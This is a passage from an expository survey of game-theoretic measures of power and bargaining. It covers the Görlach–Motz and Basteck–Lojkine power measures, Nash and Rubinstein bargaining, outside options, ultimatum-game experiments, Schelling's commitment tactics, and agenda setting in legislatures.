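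If Ana had Ben's preferences, the tax would still be 6. If she had Cleo's, it would rise to 10, which is 4 points worse for the original Ana. If all three members had switched from Ana's preferences to Cleo's, the tax would have gone from 0 to 10, a loss of 10 points for her. Ana's power is the average of the two ratios, 0 and 0.4, which is 0.2. The same steps give Cleo 0.3. Ben gets 1, because if he adopted either of the other members' preferences, the tax would move to his new preferred level.

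Görlach and Motz derive their formula from five conditions. First, a player whose preferences never affect the outcome must have a power of 0. Second, a player must have a power of 1 if, given the others' actual preferences, the outcome is always what it would be if everyone shared hers. Third, if chance decides which of several games the players will play, and they learn which before they start, a player's power must be the average of her power in those games, weighted by their probabilities. This condition applies only if the games have the same payoffs when everyone agrees. Fourth, if a small change in preferences has as much effect in one game as a large change has in another, the player must have proportionally more power in the first. Fifth, a player's power must not change if the analyst considers additional preferences that no player holds.

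Only this formula meets all five conditions in games where the players' interests conflict and differences in their preferences affect what they would get by agreeing. It also requires the theorist to know which equilibrium to expect, or at least how likely each one is.

The measure separates power from luck. Suppose player 1 automatically receives a whole cake with probability 0.9, and otherwise player 2 proposes a division that player 1 can accept or reject. If player 1 rejects it, nobody gets any cake. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 2 proposes to keep everything and player 1 accepts. Player 1's expected share is 90 percent of the cake, but player 1 has a power of 0 because the result would be the same whatever player 1 wanted.

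### Menus, freedom and power over others

The last of the five conditions is the most debatable, since it limits the comparison to preferences that other players have. Basteck and Lojkine object that this restriction makes sense only in some situations and rules out games with one player. They also object that the measure depends on the strength of preferences. If Ana's payoff fell with the square of the distance from her favorite rate, her power would rise from 0.2 to 0.32, even though she would rank the tax rates in the same order and could bring about the same ones.

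They start instead from an agent's *menu*, the set of outcomes she could bring about by reporting different preferences while everyone else's reports stay the same. Their theory covers mechanisms (rules that turn people's reports into an outcome) in which nobody can ever gain by lying. The tax council qualifies. Ana can change the result only by naming a rate above 6, which would move the tax further from the one she wants.

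| Member | Favorite rate | Görlach–Motz power | Menu | Rates in menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.2 | 6 to 10 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 1 | 0 to 10 | 11 |
| Cleo | 10 | 0.3 | 0 to 6 | 7 |

Both methods rank the members in the same order. Under both, Ana's only influence is that she can raise a tax she already thinks is too high. So neither method measures a member's ability to improve the outcome for herself.

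The tax applies to everybody, so Ana's influence over her own outcome is also her influence over Ben's and Cleo's. Influence over oneself and influence over others can differ when people receive different things. Basteck and Lojkine define an agent's *freedom* as her menu of outcomes that matter to her, and her *power over others* as her menu of outcomes that matter to others. Suppose three tenants choose among rooms a, b and c in a fixed order, and the second and third both like a best and c least. The first tenant can have any room, so her freedom covers three outcomes. The second tenant gets room b if the first takes room a, and room a otherwise, so the first tenant's power over the second covers two outcomes.

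A slave with a kind master can be satisfied without being free, but Basteck and Lojkine prove that satisfaction and freedom are linked when every combination of preferences is considered. They compare two mechanisms in which honesty is always best, and assume that any outcome could be someone's favorite. One mechanism leaves a person at least as well off as the other for every combination of preferences if and only if it always gives her a menu that includes everything on the other's menu. A person with a small menu may still get an outcome she likes under some combinations of preferences, but not under all of them.

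They also find that two attractive aims conflict when a rule must give one object to each of four or more people, leave no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off, and be impossible to manipulate, even by a group. The first aim is to give everyone a free choice of all the objects in at least some circumstances. Only a rule called top trading cycles achieves this. Each person starts with one object, and people trade in rings so that each member of a ring gets the object they most want among those left. But with some combinations of preferences, one person can then determine which of all the objects another receives. The second aim is to limit each person's influence over any other to a choice between two objects. Letting people choose in a fixed order does this, as does a slight variation with two initial owners, but these rules fix in advance who will have more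 freedom.

The method requires honesty to be the best strategy, which excludes much of politics. In the original budget game, a president willing to sign deep cuts would gain if the assembly believed she would veto them. Basteck and Lojkine hope others will extend the method to games like this, where people adjust their strategies to one another.

### A fixed space of attitudes

In *Mapping Power Relations*, De Luca (2025) also objects that Görlach and Motz leave the analyst to choose which preferences are relevant, although their final formula uses only the players' preferences. He proposes using the same set of alternative preferences for every game. Each player gives a positive, zero or negative weight to every player's payoff, including their own, and tries to maximize the weighted total. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter. With two players, each player's attitude can be drawn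 as a point on a circle that includes selfishness, pure altruism, pure malice, self-harm and every mixture between them.

De Luca measures i's power over j by varying i's goal while the other players stay selfish. He takes j's payoff when i cares only about helping j and subtracts j's payoff when i cares only about harming j. He then divides the result by the gap between what j would get if everyone tried to help j and what j would get if everyone tried to harm j.

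In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, if prisoner A wants only to help B, she will cooperate, and B will defect and get 5. If she wants only to harm B, both will defect and B will get 1. B's payoff could range from 0 to 5, so A's power over it is (5 − 1)/5, or 4/5. A selfish A gets 1, while an A who wants to harm herself cooperates and gets 0, so her power over her own payoff is 1/5. Each prisoner has four times as much power over the other's payoff as over their own.

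Power over oneself can even be negative. De Luca gives this example:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Row plays down** | 0, 2 | 2, 3 |

A selfish Row plays up, because that gives her a higher payoff whatever Column does. Column then plays left, and Row gets 1. If Row wanted to minimize her own payoff, she would play down, Column would play right, and she would get 2. Her power over her own payoff is (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3. A selfish Row would gain if she could commit to playing down.

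The fixed space removes one choice from the analyst, but De Luca still assumes that players know one another's attitudes and never settle on an equilibrium when another would be better for some of them and worse for none. His space also excludes some ordinary changes of mind. For example, no mixture of concern for Ana, Ben and Cleo would make 3 percent a council member's single favorite tax rate, although a voter could easily come to prefer it.

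### Whether power depends on preferences

All three methods use the players' preferences, which some theorists think is a mistake. Basteck and Lojkine describe a dispute in which Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argued that power is an ability to affect outcomes. People can have an ability they don't wish to use, so on this view power depends only on the game form. Napel and Widgrén instead measured power by how the outcome responds to a small change in a player's preferences, which requires the whole game, including the players' preferences.

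In the original budget game, the president would sign deep cuts, and the Görlach–Motz measure assigns the assembly a power of 1 and the president 0. If a veto gives her a payoff of 2 instead of 0, the assembly sends mild cuts, and the measure assigns the president 1 and the assembly 0. The rules are the same in both versions, so Braham and Holler could reasonably say that the president had the same power all along and that only her willingness to use it changed.

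Basteck and Lojkine address this by taking the other players' preferences as given but varying the agent's own. Their theory doesn't cover this game, but the same principle would give the president the same two possible outcomes in both versions, deep cuts if she were willing to sign them and mild cuts if she were not. Her power would depend on the assembly's preferences but not on her own. This approach still treats power as an ability, while recognizing that other people's wishes limit what anyone can do. It meets Braham and Holler's objection better than the Görlach–Motz measure does.

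Preferences can matter a great deal in practice. Görlach and Motz (2023), in *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, modelled the EU's main legislative procedure and used decisions on proposals between 2009 and 2019 to estimate the preferences of the Commission, Parliament and Council. They compared the institutions' bargaining power using an earlier formula that counts the effects on every player's payoff. The conditions behind that formula single out one measure only for two-player games.

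For the 2009–2014 parliamentary term, Parliament had a power of 0.36, the Council 0.06 and the Commission 0.04, but the Council and Commission together had 0.63. In the estimates, Parliament wants more European integration than the other two, which have similar aims. If either of them changed sides, the other would still veto what Parliament wanted, so each looks weak alone. When Görlach and Motz swapped the aims of Parliament and the Council, the two institutions' power figures also swapped almost exactly. With randomly drawn aims and equally patient institutions, all three had between 0.20 and 0.24.

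The rules therefore favor any institution only slightly, and the large differences come from what each institution wants and from existing policy. Görlach and Motz assumed, rather than directly observed, that existing policies are spread evenly along a single scale of integration and that the Commission's aims lie between those of the other two institutions. Earlier studies based on expert interviews had found the Council to be the most powerful institution.

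### Suppressed issues and shaped wants

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He judged people influential if they got their proposals adopted, and found that different people were influential on different issues. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that he had missed the power to keep a proposal from coming up. In 1974 Steven Lukes added that people can get others to comply by shaping what they want, so that no conflict appears.

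Baldwin argues that these were objections to Dahl's methods in New Haven, and that Dahl's 1957 definition already covers both kinds of power. Lukes has accepted that the definition covers both, but considers it too broad to guide research. In 2005 he also withdrew his claim that power always harms the interests of those subject to it, giving seat belts, teaching and parenting as counterexamples.

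A model with fixed preferences can deal with much of Bachrach and Baratz's objection if it includes the decision whether to make a proposal. Görlach and Motz compared three versions of a legislature with one committee and three other legislators, averaging over many possible preferences and existing policies. When the committee had to send a bill to the floor and the legislators could amend it freely, the committee's power was 0. When it could withhold the bill but the legislators could still amend whatever it sent, its power was 0.24. When it had to send a bill but the legislators could only accept or reject it, its power was 0.64. Such a model requires the theorist to know which issues could have come up, but in a real city, a proposal that nobody dared to make may leave no record.

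Lukes's objection is harder to answer. Suppose Cleo persuades Ben to want a 10 percent tax, and the tax rises to 10 percent. The Görlach–Motz measure gives Ben and Cleo the same figures as it would if Ben had changed his mind on his own. A theorist could add an earlier stage in which Cleo tries to persuade Ben, but would then need a theory of how persuasion works and of what stays fixed while Ben's wants change.

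A menu can show that someone lacks influence even when he is content. If a servant has learned to want only what his master gives him, his menu still contains a single outcome, because it depends on what he would get if he wanted something else. The analyst has to include wants the servant does not now have, and the menu cannot show who taught him to be content.

To say that shaped wants are bad for someone, a theorist also needs a standard of interests separate from those wants, and interests can conflict. Lukes discussed why steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, put up with polluted air, and assumed that they could have cleaner air without losing their jobs. Baldwin objects that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter", and complains that Lukes ignored Harsanyi's work on costs. If cleaner air would have meant losing jobs, the workers could have stayed silent because they made a hard choice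 to protect their jobs, not because they failed to see their interests. A game can represent either situation, but the theorist needs evidence about the workers' alternatives to know which one to model.

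## Bargaining power between two parties

The steelworkers' chances of winning cleaner air would have depended partly on what they and the company could each expect if they failed to agree. Theories of bargaining define these alternatives precisely. In the simplest case, two parties can share 100 if they agree how to divide it and otherwise get nothing. Almost any division leaves both better off than no agreement, so their common interest in agreeing doesn't determine who gets what. For years economists attributed the division to a vague "bargaining ability", according to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989). Even von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it depended on psychological traits outside their theory.

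### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and have equal bargaining skill. Their payoffs take account of risk, so an even chance of a payoff of 10 or 0 is exactly as good as a payoff of 5 for certain. Nash did not describe the negotiation. He asked which agreement would satisfy some general conditions, of which textbooks usually list four:

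1. Efficiency: no other possible agreement gives both parties more.
2. Symmetry: if swapping the parties would leave the problem unchanged, they get equal payoffs.
3. Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of a party's payoffs does not change the agreement.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements that the parties would not have chosen become impossible, they still choose the same one.

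Nash stated three of these as assumptions and built scale invariance into his way of measuring payoffs. Only one rule meets all four. If the parties would get d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> without an agreement, they choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains,

(u<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>1</sub>)(u<sub>2</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>).

To see why, we can measure each party's payoffs from the disagreement point, in units that make the agreement with the largest product of payoffs worth 1 to each. No possible agreement then has payoffs that sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. The possible agreements therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub> = 2. If every point in the square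 were possible, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). By independence, the parties still choose (1, 1) from the smaller set of possible agreements.

In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, can barter their belongings but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill gives up the ball even though he values it at 2 and Jack values it at only 1, because the solution maximizes the product of their gains. If he kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall from 60 to 56.

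If two people divide 100 units of money and each values money in proportion to its amount, they get 50 each. Risk aversion lowers a person's share. Suppose A's payoff is the square root of the money A receives, so that A values 25 for certain as much as an even chance of 100 or nothing. A then gets only 33⅓, the value of x that maximizes the product of the two payoffs, √x × (100 − x).

When people bargain freely in the laboratory, their agreements fit Nash's conditions of efficiency, symmetry and independence reasonably well but violate scale invariance. The most common agreement is an equal split of the money, and some pairs choose it even when one of them would have got more without an agreement. The symmetry condition rules out differences in bargaining skill, so Nash's solution cannot explain why one of two bargainers in identical positions does better.

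### Alternating offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the negotiation itself. One party proposes a division. The other either accepts it, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one period later. The parties can alternate offers forever, and neither is bound by past offers. Each party values a share received one period later at only δ times the same share today, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient party.

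Suppose both parties have the same δ, and let x be the share that a proposer gets in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next period and gets x then, which is worth δx now. The responder will therefore accept δx but nothing less. The proposer offers exactly δx and keeps the rest, so

x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ).

If δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 52.6 percent and the responder 47.4 percent, and they agree at once. As δ approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches 50–50.

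This calculation assumes that a proposer gets the same share in every equilibrium. Avner Shaked and John Sutton gave a short proof of this. Let M be the largest share a proposer could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the smallest. A responder can't expect more than δM from refusing, so a proposer can always get at least 1 − δM. A responder can always get at least δm by refusing, so a proposer never gets more than 1 − δm. Therefore M − m is at most δ(M − m), and since δ is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

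When the parties differ in patience, the same reasoning gives the first proposer a share of

(1 − δ<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − δ<sub>1</sub>δ<sub>2</sub>).

With discount factors δ<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and δ<sub>2</sub> = 0.8, party 1 gets 71 percent if it proposes first and 64 percent if party 2 does. Party 2 will accept less now because waiting reduces the value of a future share more for party 2 than for party 1.

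The result depends on how delay reduces each party's payoff. Rubinstein also considered parties who lose a fixed amount per period instead of a fraction of their share. If the first proposer's cost per period is even slightly lower than the other party's, the first proposer gets everything. If it is higher, the first proposer gets only an amount equal to the other party's cost for one period. For example, if the parties are dividing 100 and their costs are 1 and 2 per period, the first proposer gets 100 if its own cost is 1, but only 1 if its own cost is 2. If the costs are equal and not too large, there are many equilibria, some of which include delay.

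The survey by Binmore and colleagues describes two more cases in which the equilibrium may not be unique. If the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Any division can also be an equilibrium when three patient bargainers must all agree. Binmore and colleagues think the first case seldom matters in practice, because it arises only when the smallest sum a proposer can offer exceeds the other party's loss from one period's delay.

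*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows how games in which two parties take turns making offers lead to Nash's solution. The parties settle either because they are impatient or because talks might break down. In the second version, they don't mind waiting, but each refusal ends the talks with probability p. A proposer offers just enough to make the responder indifferent between accepting and refusing, so each party's gain over what it would get after a breakdown is 1 − p times as large when it responds as when it proposes. Changing the proposer therefore multiplies one party's gain by 1 − p and divides the other's by 1 − p, so the product of the gains stays the same. The two possible proposals lie on either side of the agreement with the largest product, which is Nash's solution, and both approach it as p approaches zero. Impatience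 gives the same result if the parties are equally patient.

### What a good alternative is worth

The effect of a better alternative on a party's bargaining power depends on whether the party benefits from it during the talks or only by leaving them.

Suppose A owns a machine and B owns a site, and together they can earn 100. While they negotiate, A can rent out the machine by the day, which would earn 40 in total if the talks never ended, and B earns nothing. A party's disagreement payoff is what it receives while bargaining continues without agreement, so A's is 40 and B's is 0. Agreement adds 60 to their combined earnings, and Nash's solution splits this gain equally, so A gets 70 and B gets 30.

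Now suppose the machine stands idle during the talks, but A can sell it to somebody else for 40. This is an outside option, which is what a party receives by leaving the bargaining for good. Without a buyer, two equally patient parties would split the 100 evenly. A threat to sell for 40 would not change that, because A would be giving up 50 to get 40, and B knows it. If the buyer would pay 60, A would leave rather than accept 50, so B has to offer 60. B does not have to offer more, because A has no better alternative.

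| Value of A's alternative | Split if it is a disagreement payoff | Split if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| 40 | 70–30 | 50–50 |
| 60 | 80–20 | 60–40 |

An alternative can also matter because something might end the talks against both parties' wishes. If A and B settle mainly for fear of this, the payoffs they would get after a breakdown serve as the disagreement payoffs. With the same option to sell for 40, A therefore gets 70 if the parties settle for fear of a breakdown, but only 50 if they settle to avoid delay. An analyst has to know both what alternatives the parties have and why they are in a hurry to settle.

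The outcome also depends on when a party can leave. In the standard model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to make an offer that keeps it from leaving. Shaked studied bargainers who can leave right after the other side refuses their own offer, as a trader on the telephone might. They can present an offer as final, and the game has several equilibria, in only some of which the other side believes the threat to leave.

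If the outside option is a deal with somebody else, its value may depend on bargaining too. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* examines a seller who can trade with one of two buyers. If the buyers value the good at 100 and 60, the reasoning above suggests that the seller will sell to the higher-value buyer for 60. Patient players reach this result if their strategies depend only on the current state of the bargaining. If they can also respond to earlier offers and refusals, any price from 50 to 100 can occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

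### Evidence from experiments

Economists often used to treat outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared that practice with the strategic prediction that an option affects the division only if a bargainer would otherwise leave. The strategic prediction did better, which implies a division nearer 50–50 than 70–30 in the example with an option of 40.

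*A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Munighan, 1993) reports a broader experiment that varied the discount factor, the outside options, the probability that bargaining would end and who moved first, in every combination. The results largely refuted the theoretical predictions, and bargainers often wasted part of what they could have had. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behavior tended to differ more between conditions where the theory predicted larger differences. The models seem to predict the direction in which a rule change will shift a bargain better than they predict the exact division.

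In the ultimatum game, one player makes a single offer on how to divide a sum, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If the responder cares only about money, any positive offer is better than refusing, so the proposer should keep nearly everything. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on this game in 1982. Twenty-one pairs of students divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 37 percent on average, and seven offered half. When the students played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, still far from zero.

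Many other researchers have repeated the experiment. In 2004 Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40 percent and an average rejection rate of 16 percent. Responders commonly reject about half of offers below 20 percent. Offers are lower when responders cannot refuse, which suggests that proposers are partly generous and partly afraid of rejection.

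Poor strategic reasoning is unlikely to explain these rejections, since a responder only has to choose between some money and none, without predicting what anyone else will do. Responders probably care about something besides money, such as fairness or punishing a greedy proposer. If a responder prefers nothing to any share below 30 percent, and the proposer knows this, subgame-perfect equilibrium predicts an offer of 30 percent. The experiments therefore contradict the assumption that payoffs equal money, but not necessarily the solution concept. To predict the offer, a theorist needs to know which offers people resent, which can't be derived from the rules of the game.

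### Gaining by binding oneself

Rubinstein's bargainers can always make another offer, whereas the economist Thomas Schelling considered bargaining in which one party cannot. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that wealth, intelligence and strength are not always advantages, and that a party can gain by giving up its freedom to concede.

Thomas Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and a seller who would accept $16,000 if necessary. If the buyer only says that he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. His claim is now true, and the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Any forfeit above $4,000 would have been enough.

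This is consistent with subgame-perfect equilibrium, because the bet changes the buyer's payoffs so that he really would refuse to pay more. But the example assumes a good deal:

- The commitment has to be irrevocable. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that otherwise the house will go for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. The bet works only if the third party is hard to reach or has a reason not to renegotiate.
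- The seller has to know about the commitment before making one of her own. If the two bargain by post and each has already signed a binding letter, his at $16,000 and hers at $19,000, there is no sale, although both wanted one.
- The seller must not refuse out of anger. Schelling mentions this possibility only in passing, but it deserves more weight in light of the later experiments. A successful commitment turns the negotiation into an ultimatum game, in which people often turn down small shares.

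Real negotiators rarely have a neat way to commit themselves to a demand. Schelling suggested that union leaders may stir up their members before wage talks so that management can see the leaders would lose their jobs if they accepted less than they demanded. A government can negotiate under a law that limits what it can concede and that its legislature will not meet in time to change. Negotiators can also stake their reputations on a demand by making public statements, but only if the public will learn both the demand and the result, so an opponent may insist on secrecy. Basing a demand on a principle also helps. A union can commit itself more convincingly to a cost-of-living formula that works out at $2.07½ an hour than to the bare figure, because nobody would believe that $2.07½ was acceptable and $2.02¼ was not.

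If both sides can commit at the same time, the outcome is again uncertain. In the model Nash published in 1953, each party makes one final demand. They get what they asked for if the demands are compatible, and their disagreement payoffs if not. Any efficient division that leaves neither party below its disagreement payoff is a Nash equilibrium, because each demand is a best reply to the other. To narrow the set of equilibria, Nash assumed that the parties are slightly unsure how much there is to divide, so a higher demand carries a higher risk of disagreement. As this uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria in which agreement is possible approach his bargaining solution.

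### Bargaining weights

Many applied models drop Nash's symmetry condition and give each party a weight. The parties then maximize

(u<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>A</sub>)<sup>α</sup>(u<sub>B</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>)<sup>1−α</sup>,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and economists often call it A's bargaining power. When the parties divide 100 in money and value it in proportion to its amount, A gets d<sub>A</sub> + α(100 − d<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>), the disagreement payoff plus a fraction α of the gain from agreeing.

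Sometimes a theorist can derive the weights from facts about the parties and their situation that an analyst could in principle measure before they agree. In Rubinstein's game with very short periods, the weights are inversely proportional to the parties' discount rates, the rates at which future gains lose value. If A discounts the future at 5 percent a year and B at 10 percent, A's weight is 2/3. Adding a risk of breakdown makes the weights more equal. According to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, a party's weight is then inversely proportional to the sum of its discount rate and the breakdown rate. With a breakdown rate of 20 percent a year, the ratio of A's weight to B's changes from 10:5 to 30:25, and A's weight falls to 0.55.

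Analysts often infer A's bargaining weight, α, from the agreement itself. If A gets 73 out of 100 and both disagreement payoffs are zero, α must be 0.73. Explaining A's share by that weight would be circular, since any division between 0 and 100 would have produced a matching weight. Schelling made the same complaint about definitions of bargaining strength that mean only that "negotiations are won by those who win". An estimated weight becomes informative if it predicts something else. For example, if A's disagreement payoff rises to 40 and nothing else changes, a weight of 0.73 predicts that A will get about 84, so a result of 75 would contradict it.

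A weight inferred in this way also reflects any mistake in the rest of the model. In the earlier example, A could sell the machine for 40. Two equally patient parties split the 100 evenly, because the sale is only an outside option. An analyst who wrongly treats the 40 as a disagreement payoff will conclude that A got just 10 of the 60 they gained by agreeing. The analyst will then give A a weight of only 1/6, even though neither party has any advantage.

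Even a derived bargaining weight depends on how the analyst represents the parties' preferences. Binmore and colleagues point out that different payoff functions can describe the same attitudes to time, and that with one such pair of functions, an unequal division becomes Nash's unweighted solution. The predicted division stays the same, but the formula no longer contains a difference in "power".

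With more than two parties, the outcome may not determine the weights. Görlach and Motz imagine a military alliance between a hawkish country, a dovish country and a moderate one that favors a measured response to an attack. If they agree on a measured response, the moderate country may have dominated the talks and hold all the weight, or the other two may have compromised and share the weight between them. To distinguish these cases, one would have to know what the alliance would have done if the moderate country had been hawkish.

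## Agenda setting and bargaining in legislatures

The bargains described so far required both parties' consent. A legislature usually needs only a majority, so the other members can replace anyone who asks for too much. Who benefits depends on which majority forms, and that depends heavily on who makes the proposals.

### The median voter

Sometimes one policy beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Suppose the tax council from earlier, where Ana wants 0 percent, Ben wants 6 and Cleo wants 10, votes on two rates at a time. Each member likes a rate less the further it is from their favorite in either direction, a condition called single-peaked preferences. Ben's 6 percent then beats every other rate, because Ana and Ben prefer it to anything higher, and Ben and Cleo prefer it to anything lower. With single-peaked preferences and any odd number of voters, the median voter's favorite beats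 every other option.

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs applied this reasoning to elections. If citizens vote for whichever of two parties is closer to their own position, and the parties care only about winning votes, a party at the median beats a party anywhere else. Both parties therefore adopt the median voter's favorite policy. This result, the median voter theorem, requires exactly two competitors, single-peaked preferences and policies that lie along a single line.

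Without single-peaked preferences, there may be no option that beats every other in a majority vote. Suppose Ana wants either no tax or a properly funded service, so she prefers 10 percent to 6, and Ben now prefers 0 to 10. Then 6 beats 0, 10 beats 6, and 0 beats 10.

If three parties each try to maximize their votes and voters are spread evenly along a line, there is no equilibrium in which each party picks a definite position. When all three stand at the median, each gets a third of the votes, and any of them could get nearly half by moving slightly to one side. When they spread out, the outer two gain votes by moving inward, until the middle party, squeezed between them, can win more votes by jumping outside one of them.

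Kishishita (2026), in *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value*, restores an equilibrium by assuming that each party instead maximizes its Myerson value, which is the Shapley–Shubik index adjusted so that only parties in communication can act together. Seats are proportional to votes, and two parties can negotiate directly only if their platforms lie within a distance d of each other, though a party in between can connect them.

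Suppose policy runs from 0 to 1, d is 0.2, and the parties stand at 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The middle party gets only 5 percent of the vote, so a party that maximized votes would move away. But all three parties can talk to one another and any two have a majority, so each has a power of 1/3. No party could win a majority alone or otherwise raise its power above 1/3 by moving, so this is an equilibrium.

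The model allows more than one outcome, because the outer parties could stand at any equal distance from the center up to 0.1. With four parties, the only symmetric equilibrium has two parties at 0.4 and two at 0.6. Four vote-maximizing parties would instead stand at 0.25 and 0.75. If d falls, the four parties in the equilibrium move closer together, because a party that no other party can negotiate with has little bargaining power. Assumptions about what parties want therefore affect both whether an equilibrium exists and how far apart the parties stand.

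### A single proposer

The median voter's favorite policy can win a vote only if somebody proposes it. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) studies officials who control what voters may vote on. In the simplest version of the model, an agenda setter makes one proposal, and the voters either accept it or keep the status quo.

Suppose policy runs from 0 to 100, the median voter prefers 50, and the agenda setter prefers 20. The median voter accepts any proposal at least as close to 50 as the status quo, and a majority votes with the median voter. The setter proposes the acceptable policy closest to 20.

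| Status quo | Policies the median voter accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 to 80 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 only | 50 |
| 30 | 30 to 70 | 30 |

The setter gets exactly what she wants when the status quo is 80, but she can get only 40 when it is 60, which the median voter prefers to 80. A setter can therefore benefit from a status quo that is bad for the median voter, much as the assembly in the budget game benefited because the president dreaded having no budget.

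The setter's power depends on a ban on amendments. If members could amend her proposal of 40, somebody could propose 50 and win. She also has to know what the median voter wants. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) examines the same problem when the median voter's preferences are private information. Suppose the status quo is 60 and the median voter's favorite policy is either 45 or 50. A median voter at 45 would accept 30, but one at 50 would refuse it and keep 60. If the setter's payoff falls evenly with distance from 20, she should propose 30 instead of 40, which either would accept, only if she thinks the chance of 45 is above two thirds. A median voter at 45 has a reason to pretend to be at 50, since they much prefer 40 to 30.

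### More than one dimension

Suppose three members must decide by majority vote how much to spend on schools and how much on roads. Each has a favorite budget, which we can draw as a point on a graph, and prefers budgets closer to it. If the three points form a triangle, every budget can lose to another. No budget lies on all three of the lines that join pairs of favorites, so every budget is off at least one line. Moving the budget to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to the favorites of both members on the line, who form a majority.

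A median line has no more than half the voters' favorite policies on either side. With an odd number of voters, a policy is unbeatable only if every median line passes through it, which almost never happens. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that when no policy is unbeatable, a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences and noted that the chain can end at a policy that is worse for everybody.

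Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four policies:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The status quo is Z, and the setter has no vote. She proposes Y, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to Z. Then she proposes X, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to Y, and finally W, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to X. Each proposal passes, yet all three voters prefer Z to W.

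To do this, a setter must know everyone's preferences, and voters must support even tiny improvements without looking ahead, as Feld, Grofman and Miller point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (1989). She must also be free to make as many proposals as she likes and to put the status quo to the vote first. Under ordinary parliamentary procedure, the status quo comes up last, so she can get only a policy that beats it directly. Even without that rule, moving policy away from the center of opinion can take an impractically long agenda or large swings from one side to the other. Feld and colleagues therefore expect outcomes near the center.

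The setter can sometimes get the policy she wants even when voters look ahead. If she must announce her whole agenda in advance, the best she can get in the example is X. Suppose instead that she can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote, and everyone knows there will be three rounds. If Z survives the first round, she will propose Y and then X, and the final policy will be X. If Y passes in the first round, she will propose X and then W, and the final policy will be W. The first vote is therefore a choice between X and W, and voters 1 and 3 vote for Y because they prefer W.

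Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the setter always gets her favorite policy if and only if every other policy has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. In standard models, this condition almost always holds with three or more dimensions, but usually not with one or two. On the line from 0 to 100, for example, the setter gets stuck at 40 because she wants a lower policy and the median voter wants a higher one. She can escape such limits by bundling the decision with other issues or with money for particular districts.

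The result also requires a deadline and assumes that only the setter can ever make proposals. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which a setter who can reopen the question forever has much less power, because voters fear what she will propose next.

### When anyone may be the next proposer

In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn published what became the standard model of bargaining in a legislature where the power to propose can change hands. It extends Rubinstein's alternating offers to a group. Marina Agranov's survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) sets out the rules. A committee of n members divides a fixed budget. In each round, a randomly drawn member proposes a division, and the committee votes on it without amendments. If at least q members vote yes, the game ends. Otherwise, the next round begins with another draw. As before, δ is the discount factor.

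Suppose that strategies ignore what happened in earlier rounds and treat all members alike, and that the first proposal passes. Before the draw, each member expects an average of 1/n of the budget. A member who helps to defeat a proposal can therefore expect a share worth δ/n today, and will vote for any proposal that offers at least that much. The proposer needs q − 1 votes besides her own, so she pays δ/n for each, gives the other members nothing, and keeps

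1 − (q − 1)δ/n.

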